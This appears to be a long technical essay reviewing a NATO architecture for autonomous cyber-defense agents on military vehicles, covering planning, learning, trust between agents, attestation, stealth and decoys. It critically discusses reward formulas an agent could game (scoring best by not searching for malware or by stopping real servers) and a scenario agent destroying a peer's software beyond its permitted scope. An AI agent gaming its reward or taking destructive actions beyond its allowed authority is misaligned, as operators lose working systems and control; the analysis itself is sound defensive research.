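| Restore the file | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.42 | **0.82** |
| Shut down the computer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The same ratings lead to different choices because the weights differ, so badly set weights can lead to bad choices. If integrity had a weight of 0.9 and the other goals 0.05 each, shutting down the computer would win by 0.90 to 0.86, even though it abandons the mission. Requiring a minimum level for each vital goal would prevent this.

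People could set the weights before a mission, perhaps with help from AI. Sarjakivi's *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning* compared an AI agent's plans with those human experts made at Locked Shields 2025, a NATO cyber defense exercise in which 17 teams worked from the same scenario and orders. The study covered which assets to defend first and how to allocate resources. It found that AI could make planning much faster, but people were still needed to handle a complex operating environment.

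The agent's choice of plan depends on the time available as well as its goals. Kott and colleagues contrast a parked vehicle with one in combat. The parked vehicle faces a known attack on a flaw already patched in its software, so the agent can take time to study the attacker. It creates a fake password file. If the attacker opens the file, the agent makes more, and if not, it tries a file that appears to hold classified information. In combat, a routine check finds that a system file has changed. The agent chooses a short plan and restores the file from a backup at once.

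These examples differ in more than urgency, since the attack on the parked vehicle is harmless and the attack in combat has already succeeded. They do not show what the agent should do about a successful attack on a parked vehicle, when it could reasonably either study the intruder or remove it. Restoring the file also does not remove whatever altered it, so the agent would have to keep watching for another change.

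In urgent mode, action selection takes one of the first plans it receives, so the order in which planning produces them strongly affects the agent's choice. The architecture doesn't specify that order. If the search started with drastic actions, the agent would tend to choose them in urgent mode. A builder could put a few tested, limited responses at the front of the queue, much like Théron's reflexes. The agent also needs a trustworthy sign that the situation is urgent. If it learns from the battle management system that the vehicle is in combat, malware in that system could fake a battle to rush the agent's decisions.

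### Carrying out the plan

The agent executes actions with administrator rights. It can install or remove software, scan for malware, check files, set up decoys and route the traffic of legitimate services through itself for inspection. Kott and colleagues want every action to be atomic, meaning it either finishes completely or changes nothing. The agent can delete a file this way by keeping a copy until the action finishes, but it can't undo a radio message or a rudder movement, so the guarantee covers only some of the actions an agent on a vehicle might take.

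After each action, execution monitoring records whether the agent performed the action correctly, performed it wrongly or failed to perform it. Effects monitoring checks whether the environment changed as intended. The agent needs both because it may delete a suspicious file and still see the malware's traffic continue. If either check finds a problem, the agent adjusts how it carries out the action or revises the plan. If it can do neither safely, it asks for help from other agents, the C2 node or a human operator.

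The architecture is less clear about how much of a plan the agent should commit to. In the planning chapter, the agent takes the first action, observes the result and expects an updated plan before continuing. Elsewhere, action execution runs the planned actions in their scheduled order. Replanning after every action copes better with a flawed *fw* and an enemy who reacts, but it takes longer and requires more sensing, which malware may notice. Running the whole plan is better when a half-finished response would be worse than none, such as when the agent has stopped a service but not yet restarted it.

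### Learning from experience

The agent's experience is a record of actions, observations and values, where each value measures how close the resulting state is to the goal. The agent divides this record into short episodes. In one example from Kott and colleagues, the agent checks the file system, finds an unexpected file, deletes it, and then sees traffic to the enemy's control server. The episode has a value of −0.09.

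The designers sketch three ways to use past episodes. The simplest is case-based reasoning, in which the agent looks for an episode that began like the present one. For example, an agent that has just taken actions 13 and 76 and is seeking a value of at least 0.75 might find an episode in which actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 led to a value of 0.83. It would then take actions 6 and 52. People can easily inspect this method because the agent can show which case it copied. But a plan that worked once may have worked by luck, or against different malware. The sketch also leaves out observations, states and imperfect matches, as the designers acknowledge.

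Another option is a neural network that takes in recent actions and observations and scores every possible next action. In one example, the network gives three actions scores of 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, and the agent takes the one with 0.79. A real agent might choose among thousands. The method was inspired by a network that learned to play Atari video games, and it doesn't need *fw* because it learns the value of actions directly. Drašar doubted that this success would carry over to cyber defense, which had no simulator to train in, many more possible actions and a much stronger opponent than a 1980s arcade game. Researchers have since built simulators, but the other two objections remain. A controller can also learn very little from a score about why the agent chose an action.

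The agent could also learn the reward function, the rule that defines success. A human expert or another agent would demonstrate good behavior, and the agent would infer the goal behind it. This could help where nobody can write down the goal precisely. However, if the agent infers the wrong goal, it could become very good at pursuing it.

Writing the reward by hand has similar dangers. As a simple illustration, Kott and colleagues suggest that experts could rate how strongly each observation points to enemy activity, and that the negative of the sum of their ratings could serve as the value. They say this isn't really workable. One reason is that an agent would get its best score by not looking for malware at all.

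Another appendix describes AGENTX, a simple agent that manages decoy servers in a cloud network. Its reward is

R = *a* × (attacks on decoys ÷ attacks on real servers) + *b* × (resources freed ÷ total resources) + *c* × (justified calls for help ÷ false alarms)

where *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each part. Nothing in the formula rewards keeping the real servers running. In one version the agent can stop them, which would free resources and leave fewer real servers to attack, so two of the three parts could rise while the network's users lost their service. The third part is undefined until the agent has raised a false alarm.

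### How much to learn during a mission

Kott and colleagues describe three regimes for learning in the field. In one, the agent learns nothing during the mission and relies on databases loaded beforehand, including details of the networks it will protect. This regime needs the fewest resources and is the easiest to certify, since engineers test the same agent that goes into combat. However, a new attack technique could defeat the agent repeatedly until it returns to base.

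Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, studied this weakness in a simulated company network. They trained defenders against two fixed attackers, then introduced attackers that could flood machines with traffic and use a stealthy exploit that cut the chance of detection from 95% to 10%. Retraining against attackers that had learned to use these new actions made the defenders much stronger, and they stayed robust against the old attackers. The retraining took place in the simulator, so the result supports regular updates between missions more than learning during an attack.

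A second regime lets the agent learn during the mission but only to report what it finds, without changing its own behavior. Other platforms may benefit, and engineers can check the lessons before anyone uses them. Learning still uses the agent's memory and processing power, and the agent gains nothing until the next update. If the enemy captures the platform, the agent may also be carrying a record of what its side knows.

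With full learning, the agent updates its databases, and even its goals and policies, during combat. It can adapt to new malware, but the malware can also shape what it learns, for example by staging harmless events that make a bad response look successful. Learning also makes the agent harder to certify. Kott and colleagues note that training changes an agent, and they call for new ways to certify it. An agent that learns in combat would raise this problem on every mission because it would keep changing.

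The designers also suggest that agents experiment during quiet periods. The agent on a parked vehicle could close a network port, see which service stops, and reopen it. This would supply the causal knowledge that *fw* needs, under conditions that people control. The designers concede that such experiments would be inappropriate in most military situations. They seem best suited to a maintenance depot, where a mistake would do little harm and someone could repair it.

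### What the designers left open

Kott and colleagues had not yet studied how several agents would build a joint plan, how an agent should update a plan while carrying it out, or how it would monitor its own security. They list "self-assurance" as a component but say it still needs to be defined. Nobody has specified the calculation that turns sensor readings into a world state. The world model also lacks a formal language, and the data formats are unspecified, so two teams could follow the architecture and still build agents that couldn't exchange a description of the same attack.

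The proposed roadmap takes eight to nine years. The first phase, of about two years, covers knowledge-based planning and execution and ends with tests against experienced human defenders. The second, of about three years, adds learning, a structured world model and the handling of conflicting goals. The last three to four years are for collaboration, human interaction, stealth and trustworthiness. This order is awkward because the first-phase planner already needs some model of the world, and stealth affects how often the agent can sense its environment even in that phase.

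### Language models as planners

Language models make it easier to write *fa* and *fw* for a real computer, which was one of the designers' main difficulties. They learn a good deal about attacks and repairs from training on large amounts of text, and they can read logs directly and write commands that a machine can run. But they may also hallucinate actions that sound right and don't work. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) therefore uses the model to generate candidate actions and chooses among them by expected recovery time.

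*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) presents an agent that runs a cycle very close to the designers' on a single small model of 14 billion parameters. The model estimates how far recovery has progressed through six stages, from containing the attack to restoring service. It proposes three actions, as *fa* would, and simulates three possible recoveries after each, as *fw* would. The agent takes the action with the shortest average recovery and compares the real alerts with the ones it predicted. If they differ too much, it revises its guess about the attacker's tactics and plans again. This prunes the tree drastically, to nine simulated futures per decision instead of millions.

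On records of past incidents, the agent recovered up to 23% faster than much larger models. However, the researchers measured time in steps and used another language model, GPT-5.2, to judge which steps were useful. GPT-5.2 also revised the guesses about tactics, which required an internet connection that a jammed drone wouldn't have. The small model was much worse at predicting alerts during normal activity than during most of the common attacks, because false alarms follow no pattern. This is a serious weakness because the agent has to distinguish attacks from normal activity.

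It was also slow. A five-action plan took about 20 minutes on a data-center processor, or roughly 27 seconds for each simulated recovery. In the earlier example, malware that needs an hour on average would have a 28% chance of finishing within those 20 minutes. If the agent carried out each action immediately after choosing it, the first would come after about four minutes, when the malware would have only a 6% chance of having finished. Malware that needs 40 seconds would almost certainly have finished by then.

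The same three researchers later returned part of the planning to conventional software. In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026), a classical planner simulates how the attack may spread and decides which machine to recover first. A small language model then writes the commands. Before using them, the agent tests them in a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network, and rejects any that fail to run. Five servers can be recovered in 120 different orders and ten in about 3.6 million, so the planner considers only orders derived from its previous choice.

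This agent recovered a five-server test network in around 90% of runs, while frontier models that followed the same order of recovery succeeded in less than 75%. The reported recovery times leave out planning, running the model and testing the commands, so they can't show whether the agent would be fast enough in combat. The experiments also ran on the digital twin itself, so they couldn't reveal mismatches between the twin and a real network. The researchers warn that planning suffers when the agent misjudges the attacker's tactics. The agent's most dangerous opponents would be evading defenses, but when the model reported evasion in the tests, it was right only 42% of the time.

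*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mostly tests defenses instead of predicting their effects. One language model agent suggests a defense, another turns it into device commands and a third criticizes the result. The system then repeats the original attack on an emulated network running real manufacturers' firmware, and a fourth agent judges whether the defense helped. Of the defenses the system generated, 46.7% hindered the attack without breaking basic connectivity, compared with 10.7% for a single agent with the same model and tools. About three-quarters of the improvement came from dividing the roles and the rest from repeated criticism. Any reduction in the attack's progress counted as hindering it, and the attacker never changed its plan in response. People would still have to install the defenses on a real network.

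A small vehicle could hardly run such trials during a fight. But the designers already expected engineers to prepare *fa* and *fw* before a mission and update them at overhaul. Language models could do much of that work at the depot, where they would have hours to propose responses, test them on a copy of the vehicle's systems and discard any that break something. The agent on board could then search a short list of tested actions, which needs far less computing power. It would still have to improvise against attacks nobody at the depot had anticipated.

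## Placing agents on a platform and letting them trust each other

The decision cycle describes a single agent, but a platform contains several computers that need defending. The platform's builders have to decide how many agents to install, where each one runs, and whether any of them gives orders to the rest.

### One agent or many

Kott and colleagues sketch three designs. In a society of specialized agents, each agent handles one function, such as sensing, planning or acting. A swarm consists of agents that each perform every function and respond to an attack together. An autonomous collaborative agent also performs every function, but it defends its own part of the platform alone and contacts others only when it needs help and can reach them.

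Specialized agents suit small computers because no single machine has to hold the whole defender. But if malware disables one specialist, the others can't finish their work. If five specialists each have a 5% chance of being disabled during a fight, and the failures are independent, all five survive 77% of the time. A spare for each would raise this to about 99% but take up more memory. Kott and colleagues don't settle how a replacement would recover what its predecessor knew, or whether anyone could hide the heavy traffic between specialists from the malware.

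A swarm avoids this weakness, but Kott notes that its designers would need rules for admitting new members and ways to deal with unplanned group behavior.

The architecture does not officially favor any of these designs, and the choice depends on factors such as the platform's layout, computing capacity and cost. But its chapter on collaboration effectively assumes the third, since it requires every agent to be able to solve its problem alone. That requirement makes sense on a jammed network, where agents may be unable to communicate. The roadmap, however, ends only when agents jointly defeat an attack that none could handle alone, so a builder would eventually have to support both independent and joint operation.

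Several agents also need a way to coordinate. A master agent can evaluate all the data and send orders to client agents, which may be simple scripts or full copies of the master, ready to take over. Alternatively, the agents can form a network of equals that negotiate their tasks. Kott and colleagues consider the network more resilient because it has no single point of failure, and an agent cut off from the rest can still protect its own system. However, communication in the network is more complicated. On a vehicle with six computers, a master has five links to its clients, while six equals have 15 possible links to secure.

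Certification, however, favors centralization. In the 2017 workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Thomas and Drašar expected agents on mobile platforms to sit at one central point, because intelligent behavior spread across every subsystem would be hard to accredit. A master with full copies as clients is a reasonable compromise, but it needs a strict rule for when a client can take over. Otherwise, a client that has only lost its link to the master might promote itself, and the vehicle would have two masters undoing each other's work.

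Copies also share the same flaws. Thomas and Drašar suggested running three implementations and letting the majority choose the next action. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Three identical copies with the same data would make the same mistakes, so voting would not reduce errors. Other contributors to the workshop gave the example of network gateways that all slow down when traffic surges, choking the network in an emergency. They wanted devices to use different decision rules, which would mean more software to write and certify.

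### Outside the operating system, on the same device

The 28-second scenario calls for a hardware-level separation between the agent and the operating system it protects, because malware in control of an operating system can disable or deceive the defensive programs on it. The agent could then inspect the system's files and state from outside, where the malware could neither see it nor tamper with it. A sensor elsewhere on the network would also be out of the malware's reach, but it couldn't read the device's file system, so the agent has to be on the same device.

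A hypervisor, a layer of software that runs operating systems inside virtual machines, makes this possible. According to *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025), software in the virtual machine can't alter software in the hypervisor, while the hypervisor can read the machine's entire memory and processor state and step in when the machine tries to execute certain instructions. Researchers have used hypervisors to watch for intruders since 2003. Observation from outside remains popular because software inside the virtual machine has difficulty detecting it, according to *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026).

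The outside view is harder to interpret. The agent sees raw bytes and has to work out which of them represent a running program or an open file, a difficulty known as the semantic gap. The layout of those bytes differs between operating systems and versions, which complicates the scenario because its agents are meant to move between devices whatever system they run.

Acting from outside can be difficult too. AGENTX, the simple decoy-managing agent, runs at the hypervisor level but relies on small helper programs inside each virtual server to plant fake files and quarantine suspicious ones. Malware could find and disable those helpers.

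The arrangement also depends on the hypervisor being sound. *RealmEye* (2026) describes newer processors that deliberately bar the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory, in case the hypervisor is hostile, so the usual method fails on them. One earlier system solved the problem by putting the agent inside the virtual machine, in a privileged compartment that the operating system can't access. Separating the agent from the operating system therefore matters more than placing it outside the virtual machine. The scenario leaves this separation unclear because the agent runs in a "container". Ordinary containers share the core of the host's operating system, so malware that controls the core also controls the containers.

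An agent needs memory, processing power and access. A full snapshot of a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory takes another 8 gigabytes to store. The agent also has to store its world model. It can compute the model itself, which makes its program larger, or download it, which requires a working link. It must see all the relevant traffic and reach every processor it protects. Théron and Kott add that the agent must be compatible with the platform's other security software, which might otherwise stop or destroy it.

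Sensors and actuators are the hardest case because many of them use tiny microcontrollers. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (Frolikov, Prapty and Kim, 2025) describes typical ones with at most 64 kilobytes of memory and no means of isolating one program from another. That is too little memory for a hypervisor, let alone a planner. An agent on a larger computer would have to watch the device's messages and perhaps rely on a small checking routine built into the device's hardware.

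### An attack through maintenance equipment

In the architecture's example, a parked vehicle is infected through maintenance equipment. Each of the main systems has an agent, and the agents form a network of equals. The table shows the attack stage by stage.

| Stage | What the malware does | What the agents see and do |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | Crosses from the maintenance equipment to the vehicle management system | The agent there logs account activity, file transfers and configuration changes |
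| Reconnaissance | Records traffic, searches for the battle management system and scans it for weaknesses | The vehicle management agent detects the scan and alerts the agents on the target systems. It also alerts its own host system, which leads to diagnostics and a notice to the C2 node |
| First move | Notices the diagnostics and breaks into the battle management system | The agent there sees an unauthorized change to a configuration file and calls for diagnostics. An agent at the C2 node notices the growing number of alerts and queries the vehicle's agents |
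| Second move | Tries to take over a radio channel | The communication system's agent, already warned, has its system refuse configuration changes that lack special recovery privileges. The takeover fails |
| Recovery | Keeps scanning for other targets | The agents isolate their systems and start recovery. Technicians find the malware and use the logs to trace its path |

The example is a good argument for using several agents. Only the vehicle management agent could record the infection, and only the battle management agent saw the altered file. The radio survived because its agent had received information from the others. A single master agent on the vehicle management system would have run on the same computer as the malware from the start.

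The agents responded less well. The first agent reported the scan to the infected vehicle management system, which alerted the malware, and the malware attacked as soon as it detected the diagnostics. The notice to the C2 node then traveled through the battle management system and the radio, the malware's next two targets, so a capable attacker could have deleted it. An agent outside the operating system could have examined the vehicle management system without alerting the malware and warned the other agents first.

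The battle management agent had the same warning as the radio's agent, but only the radio's agent is described as locking its system's configuration. If both had done so after the scan, the malware might not have spread beyond its first host. Locking would have caused little disruption on a parked vehicle, though a technician with a legitimate update would have had to wait.

The example also assumes that the agents trust each other. The first warning came from an infected computer. If the malware had captured the agent there, that agent could have stayed silent or sent false alarms about healthy systems, so the radio's agent needed some reason to trust the warning.

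### Keys and fake agents

Cryptographic keys let an agent prove who it is. Kott and colleagues expect friendly agents to carry keys that are installed before the mission in protected hardware, where malware can't copy them. Requiring a valid key to join the network also guards against a Sybil attack, in which the enemy adds fake agents to influence joint decisions.

On one vehicle, every pair of agents can share its own key. In a network of 1,000 agents, each would need 999 keys. At 32 bytes apiece, these would fill half the memory of a 64-kilobyte microcontroller. Kott and colleagues mention a cheaper scheme for small devices, in which each device receives *m* keys chosen at random from a pool of *S*. Two devices can talk directly if they have a key in common, which happens with probability

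1 − C(*S* − *m*, *m*) / C(*S*, *m*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* keys from *a*. With 50 keys from a pool of 1,000, the probability is about 93%. But an enemy who opens up one captured device gets 5% of the pool. Ten captured devices would expose about 40% of the links between the remaining ones. Since several devices hold the same key, a valid message also doesn't prove which of them sent it. The scheme suits cheap sensors better than agents with the power to delete software.

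A more basic limit of keys is that a valid signature shows that a message came from the right device, but not who controls that device. Hardware can stop malware from copying a key, but malware that controls the agent may still be able to use the hardware to sign its own messages.

### Checking a peer's software

Remote attestation is meant to fill this gap. One device, the verifier, sends another a fresh random number. The other device computes a keyed checksum over that number and its own software and sends the checksum back. The verifier compares it with the checksum that unaltered software would produce. The random number keeps malware from replaying an old answer.

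Kott and colleagues want every agent to have a hardware root of trust for this purpose, such as a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements of the device's software. They point out that the TPM measures the software only at start-up. A drone could pick up malware an hour into its flight and still report the clean measurements from start-up, because a new request only returns the stored values. To detect the malware, the drone would have to measure its software again.

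Nobody has settled how often to check devices for tampering. *ESAU* (2026), which presents a scheme for checking groups of devices, uses intervals of 30 minutes to an hour after finding no practical standard in earlier research. Keylime, an existing attestation system, checks every two seconds by default. If malware strikes at a random moment, does its work in 40 seconds and then erases itself, a check every half hour has about a 2% chance of catching it, while a check every two seconds would catch it. However, Frolikov and colleagues cite a microcontroller that needs 450 milliseconds to compute a checksum over 4 kilobytes. Checking every two seconds would use more than a fifth of its processing time, which a device that controls a brake may not be able to spare.

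Other methods use fewer resources. One existing design keeps a protected record of when the program memory last changed. The device attests to this short record instead of the whole memory, and the record still shows a later time of change even if malware has erased itself. Another design prevents unauthorized changes and resets the device if anything attempts one. A reset is safe for a warehouse sensor but could be dangerous in the steering system of a fast-moving vehicle.

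Checking devices at different times creates another loophole. If the verifier finds the battle management system clean at noon, malware can move there from the vehicle management system at 12:02 and erase itself from its old host, which then passes its own check at 12:05. Both systems pass, although one or the other was infected the whole time. Frolikov and colleagues largely close this loophole by having all devices measure themselves almost simultaneously. They also reserve part of each device's network interface for the checks, so malware can't discard the requests.

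The design assumes a trusted verifier and a network that stays connected during the check, and leaves out jamming and physical tampering. These assumptions are plausible for the wiring inside a vehicle but much less so for the links between vehicles in combat. An agent that gets no answer can't tell whether its peer is jammed or compromised.

Attestation also works poorly for agents that learn. A verifier can compare an agent's program with a known original, but there is no original for what the agent has learned in the field. If the verifier ignores the learned data, an agent with unaltered software will pass even if what it has learned is dangerously wrong.

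### Reputation and shared learning

Agents can also judge each other by behavior. Kott and colleagues suggest reputation scores based on what other agents have observed, and want each agent to be able to profile its peers when it has no link to the C2 node. Such scores could be used to detect an agent whose software is intact but whose actions are harmful.

Clulow and Moore, in *Suicide for the Common Good*, argue that reputation systems are really voting systems and share their weaknesses. Voting takes time, and captured agents can vote against honest ones without penalty, gather in one place to form a majority, or misbehave in front of too few witnesses to trigger a decision. The *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) reports the majority problem in networks of civilian cars, where an attacker with a local majority can have honest vehicles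 expelled. On a platform with five agents, an attacker could do the same by capturing three.

Through shared learning, a captured agent could influence the others more subtly, passing on lessons that leave them more exposed, such as a report that a hostile program is harmless. Suppose that nine honest agents rate a program's danger at 0.9 and a captured one rates it at 0. The average drops to 0.81, and agents that block anything above 0.85 will let the program run. Taking the median, the middle value, keeps the rating at 0.9, but it would also ignore an honest agent that was the only one to have encountered a new attack. Kott and colleagues propose that the C2 node compare reports with other sources, which requires a link. Without one, an agent could accept lessons that tighten its defenses and hold back any that loosen them. The enemy could then still cause false alarms, but it couldn't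 easily make the agents miss attacks.

### Destroying a peer

At the end of the 28-second scenario, Blue-17 destroys the software of its peer Blue-23 because of one invalid signature and replaces it with a copy of itself. This is a bad decision, even though the scenario is written so that it turns out well.

An invalid signature is weak evidence of compromise. Blue-23's key may have expired, a faulty update may have changed the message format, or the message may have suffered damage on the way. Someone else may also have forged it. Forgery is in fact the more natural explanation, since an outsider lacks the key, while malware that has captured Blue-23 can probably use it. Suppose that 5% of agents are compromised, that a compromised agent's messages carry bad signatures 10% of the time, and that messages in a healthy agent's name do so 2% of the time. The chance that Blue-23 is compromised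 is then

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 21%

With these invented figures, Blue-17 would be destroying a healthy peer about four times out of five.

The enemy could also exploit the rule without capturing any agents, by sending each one a badly signed message in another's name. The agents would then start destroying each other. The fresh copies would limit the damage, but each replaced agent would lose its records of the attack.

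The replacement step is itself risky. Blue-17 relies on the software that manages Blue-23's container to install the copy, although it has just concluded that the enemy controls that device. If Blue-17 is the compromised one, its power to overwrite peers gives the malware a way to spread. Kott and colleagues suggest requiring the consent of several nodes before an agent copies itself to a new device. Blue-17 had received nothing from Blue-19, its only other peer, so this safeguard would have prevented the replacement.

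In *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks*, Moore, Clulow and colleagues (2007) consider much the same problem in networks without a central authority, including military sensor networks. They call it foolish to remove a node on a single unsupported accusation, because messages go missing for many innocent reasons and a bad node can accuse a good one. They propose reelection, in which each node must regularly collect approval from its neighbors to stay in the network. A bad node drops out when its neighbors withhold approval. But jamming would also keep honest agents from collecting approvals, and the network might expel them.

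Clulow and Moore's more radical proposal lets an agent remove another on its own authority, but only if it leaves the network too. A captured agent can then remove only one honest agent. They set conditions for this, including that the nodes be of similar value and that two honest nodes rarely accuse each other. A swarm of several hundred cheap sensors may meet these conditions. A vehicle with five agents would lose two of them with each accusation, and an enemy could use a single forged message to trick one honest agent into accusing another, removing both.

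*GrandDetAuto* (2019) describes a fairer procedure for large autonomous networks. When one node accuses another, a jury of other nodes examines both, which exposes a false accuser. The procedure needs enough honest nodes within reach, so it cannot help an agent as isolated as Blue-17.

The scenario also breaks the architecture's rule, which Kott and colleagues state early on, that an agent may take destructive action only on the computer where it resides. Two later passages conflict with this rule too. In one, neighboring agents respond to an infected device by running actions on it with administrator rights. In the other, an agent investigates a suspicious device and deletes the malware there. Kott and colleagues never resolve these conflicts, and a nation that built its agents from the later chapters would give them far more power than the rule allows.

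The rule is worth keeping because Blue-17 could have protected itself without touching Blue-23's device. It could have rejected the message, stopped accepting data from Blue-23, deleted their shared keys and queued a warning to the C2 node until the link returned. It could also have asked Blue-23 to attest to its software. The collaboration chapter describes a gentler model, in which one agent warns another about a malicious service and the second agent decides whether to shut the service down, finish its current plan first or ignore the warning.

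With this restraint, if malware controls the agent on a steering computer, the other agents can refuse its messages but can't stop the malware from turning the wheels. Builders could add a gateway that disconnects a suspect computer from the vehicle's controls and hands them to a backup. The gateway could require agreement from two agents that have passed a recent check, and a person could reverse the decision later because nothing would have been deleted.

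## Keeping the agent hidden and running

An agent must keep running to check its peers, and in the 2023 book, Kott expects hostile malware to give high priority to finding and disabling it, much as today's malware switches off antivirus software. The threat would grow as agents became common, since few attackers would bother to study a prototype on a handful of vehicles. If many nations built agents from one template, an enemy who captured one copy could prepare malware against all of them.

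### From whom the agent hides

Kott and colleagues define stealth as minimizing the chance that malware detects the agent's presence or activity, and hiding one does not hide the other. In the maintenance example, the malware never found an agent, but it attacked as soon as it detected the diagnostics an agent had prompted. An agent might conceal its presence for a whole mission, but malware will detect when its own files disappear or its connections stop working. Stealth is therefore most valuable before the first visible countermeasure, which is a reason to prepare several actions and carry them out together.

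The definition mentions only hiding from malware. The controller keeps the right to observe the agent, and the agent has to report to it on request. Kott and colleagues don't say whether the technicians who maintain the platform should be able to see the agent. A technician who found an unlisted program with administrator rights would have good reason to remove it, so the owners need a record of every agent, kept where malware on the platform can't read it.

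Taken literally, the definition would favor an agent that never ran, since that would be the hardest to detect. A builder needs an acceptable level of risk over a stated time. Suppose that each scan of the computer has one chance in a thousand of giving the agent away. An agent that scans once a minute for eight hours makes 480 scans, and the chance that malware notices at least one is

1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 38%

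Scanning every ten minutes cuts this to about 5%. But malware that arrives between scans has an average of five minutes before the next scan, instead of 30 seconds.

Besides stealth, self-preservation includes surviving an attack and recovering from it. An agent that relied on stealth alone would have no defense once malware found it.

### Hiding the program and its messages

A small program is easier to hide. The agent Blue-17, from the 28-second scenario, monitors the network with FAST-D, an intrusion detection program that needs far less computing power than the alternatives. FAST-D searches the contents of network traffic for known byte patterns, so it can't find malware in encrypted messages. Running the agent outside the operating system also hides it from most malware inside the system, but its messages still have to cross a network that the malware may be monitoring.

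Blue-17 therefore encrypts each message, splits it into small segments, blends them into ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes. The C2 node's address also changes over time, by a rule that all the agents know. Kott and colleagues don't discuss how well this would work under radio silence, when there is no ordinary traffic to hide in. Inside a vehicle, malware could also detect the agent by using the same baseline of normal traffic that the agent uses to detect malware. An enemy who captures one agent also learns the address rule and can follow the C2 node until someone gives all the other agents a new one.

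Under severe attack, an agent can make itself undiscoverable to other agents, or the C2 node can order it to. Friendly agents that arrive later and need help then cannot find it either.

The agent's stored records could also expose it. The scenario's designers suggest splitting them into fragments spread over many devices, so that an enemy who captures a few devices can't reconstruct the records. If the agent needed every fragment, losing one device would make the records unrecoverable. A scheme that could rebuild them from any three of five fragments would survive the loss of two devices, but an enemy who captured three could also rebuild them.

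### Decoys beside the real systems

The agent can also give malware false things to find. *Strategic Cyber Camouflage* (Kiekintveld, Laszka and colleagues, 2023), a chapter of Kott's book, describes two common techniques: decoys and obfuscation, which obscures what an attacker sees. It uses game theory to choose where and how to deploy them, and machine learning to make decoys more convincing. *Adversarial Reconnaissance Mitigation and Modeling* (Roy, Sharmin and colleagues, 2023), by the same researchers and a colleague, also covers moving target defense, which keeps changing addresses or configurations so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date.

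These methods protect the next computer better than the one already infected. Roy and colleagues note that once an attacker has high privileges on a machine, defenders have less chance of detecting or hindering the attacker's exploration of it. The NATO group assumed that the malware would have such privileges, so decoys on a vehicle would mainly slow its spread from one computer to another.

AHEAD, which Fabio De Gaspari and Luigi Mancini describe in an appendix to the architecture, puts decoys on working computers. A container called a Pot runs fake services beside the real ones. No legitimate program should need a fake service, so any contact with one is a strong sign of an intruder. The Pot logs the contact and reports it to a controller program, which can change the fake services to keep the intruder busy and learn more about it. The container makes it harder for an intruder to move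 from the Pot to the host, and access controls limit the harm to the host if an intruder takes over the Pot. However, malware that already controls the host's operating system can detect that the Pot is a container. In 2019 the Pot was a prototype and the controller was still in development, so the full cycle from detection to response was still undemonstrated.

Kott requires the agent not to deceive friendly agents or human operators, but decoys can fool them too, because a fake password file looks the same to everyone who opens it. A backup program that copied every file would set off the decoy's alarm, and another agent's scan might too. The owners could give friendly software a list of decoys, but malware that found the list could avoid them all.

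*Honeypot Deception Tactics* (Rowe, 2018) argues that decoys work best when attackers don't recognize them, and that varying the deception makes it more effective. But Roy and colleagues cite research showing that attackers who run botnets (networks of hijacked computers) can identify decoys in them. Roy and colleagues also object that most game-theoretic models assume reconnaissance always reveals certain facts, and leave out how an attacker's beliefs change as evidence accumulates. They propose modeling those beliefs with Bayes' rule.

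A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose a vehicle has one real battle management system and four decoys that look like it. Malware that picks one at random hits a decoy 80% of the time. Now suppose it has a test that exposes 90% of decoys but also wrongly rejects the real system 10% of the time. If a system passes the test, the chance that it is a decoy is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 31%

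If the decoys vary enough that the test exposes only half of them, the chance rises to 69%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that improving a few decoys can help more than adding many poor ones, especially on a vehicle with little spare memory.

If malware recognizes a decoy, the decoy is also a sign that somebody is defending the platform, which makes it harder for the agent to stay hidden. One possible solution would be to install decoys on every platform, with or without an agent, so that finding one reveals little about whether an agent is present.

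### Feeding false information to malware

In another appendix, Jinpeng Wei, Ehab Al-Shaer and Mohammed Noraden Alsaleh go further, treating captured malware as a channel through which a defender can send false information to the attacker. In one of their examples, malware steals login details for a file server. The defender sets up a fake server, lets the malware steal its login details, and watches what the attacker does there.

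Their system first runs the malware under symbolic execution, a form of analysis that replaces the values the computer returns with variables and follows every branch the program could take. The analysis covers about 130 of the functions that programs use to interact with Windows. It maps the malware's branches and the facts about the computer that each one depends on, such as its clock, network address or keyboard layout. Defenders can then choose which facts to falsify.

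They want a set of false facts that affects every route to the malware's goal, is consistent, and costs as little as possible. If *xᵢ* is 1 when the defender falsifies fact *i* and 0 otherwise, and *cᵢ* is the cost, the problem is to minimize

Σ *cᵢxᵢ*

so that every route includes at least one falsified fact, and *xⱼ* = 1 whenever fact *j* has to change to make another falsified fact believable.

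For example, suppose that malware has three routes to its goal:

| False fact | Routes affected | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stored password | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| Clock | 2 and 3 | 1, plus 3 to make the file dates match |
| Network address | 3 | 2 |
| Keyboard layout | 1 | 2 |

The defender's best option is to falsify the password and network address, at a cost of 5. Falsifying only the clock and keyboard layout would cost 3, but malware could detect the deception by comparing the clock with the file dates. Changing the dates to match would raise the cost to 6.

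The prototype was much simpler than the design. It recognized malware by comparing files with known samples, so it would have missed malware that nobody had seen before. Its only prepared deception was for the saved passwords of one file transfer program.

The method is also poorly suited to a jammed drone. Malware without a working link can't send false information back to an attacker, and deliberately running live malware requires a separate virtual machine and a good deal of confidence that the malware can't escape it. A headquarters or laboratory could instead use the method to learn what a captured sample looks for, then send agents in the field ready-made decoys based on the results.

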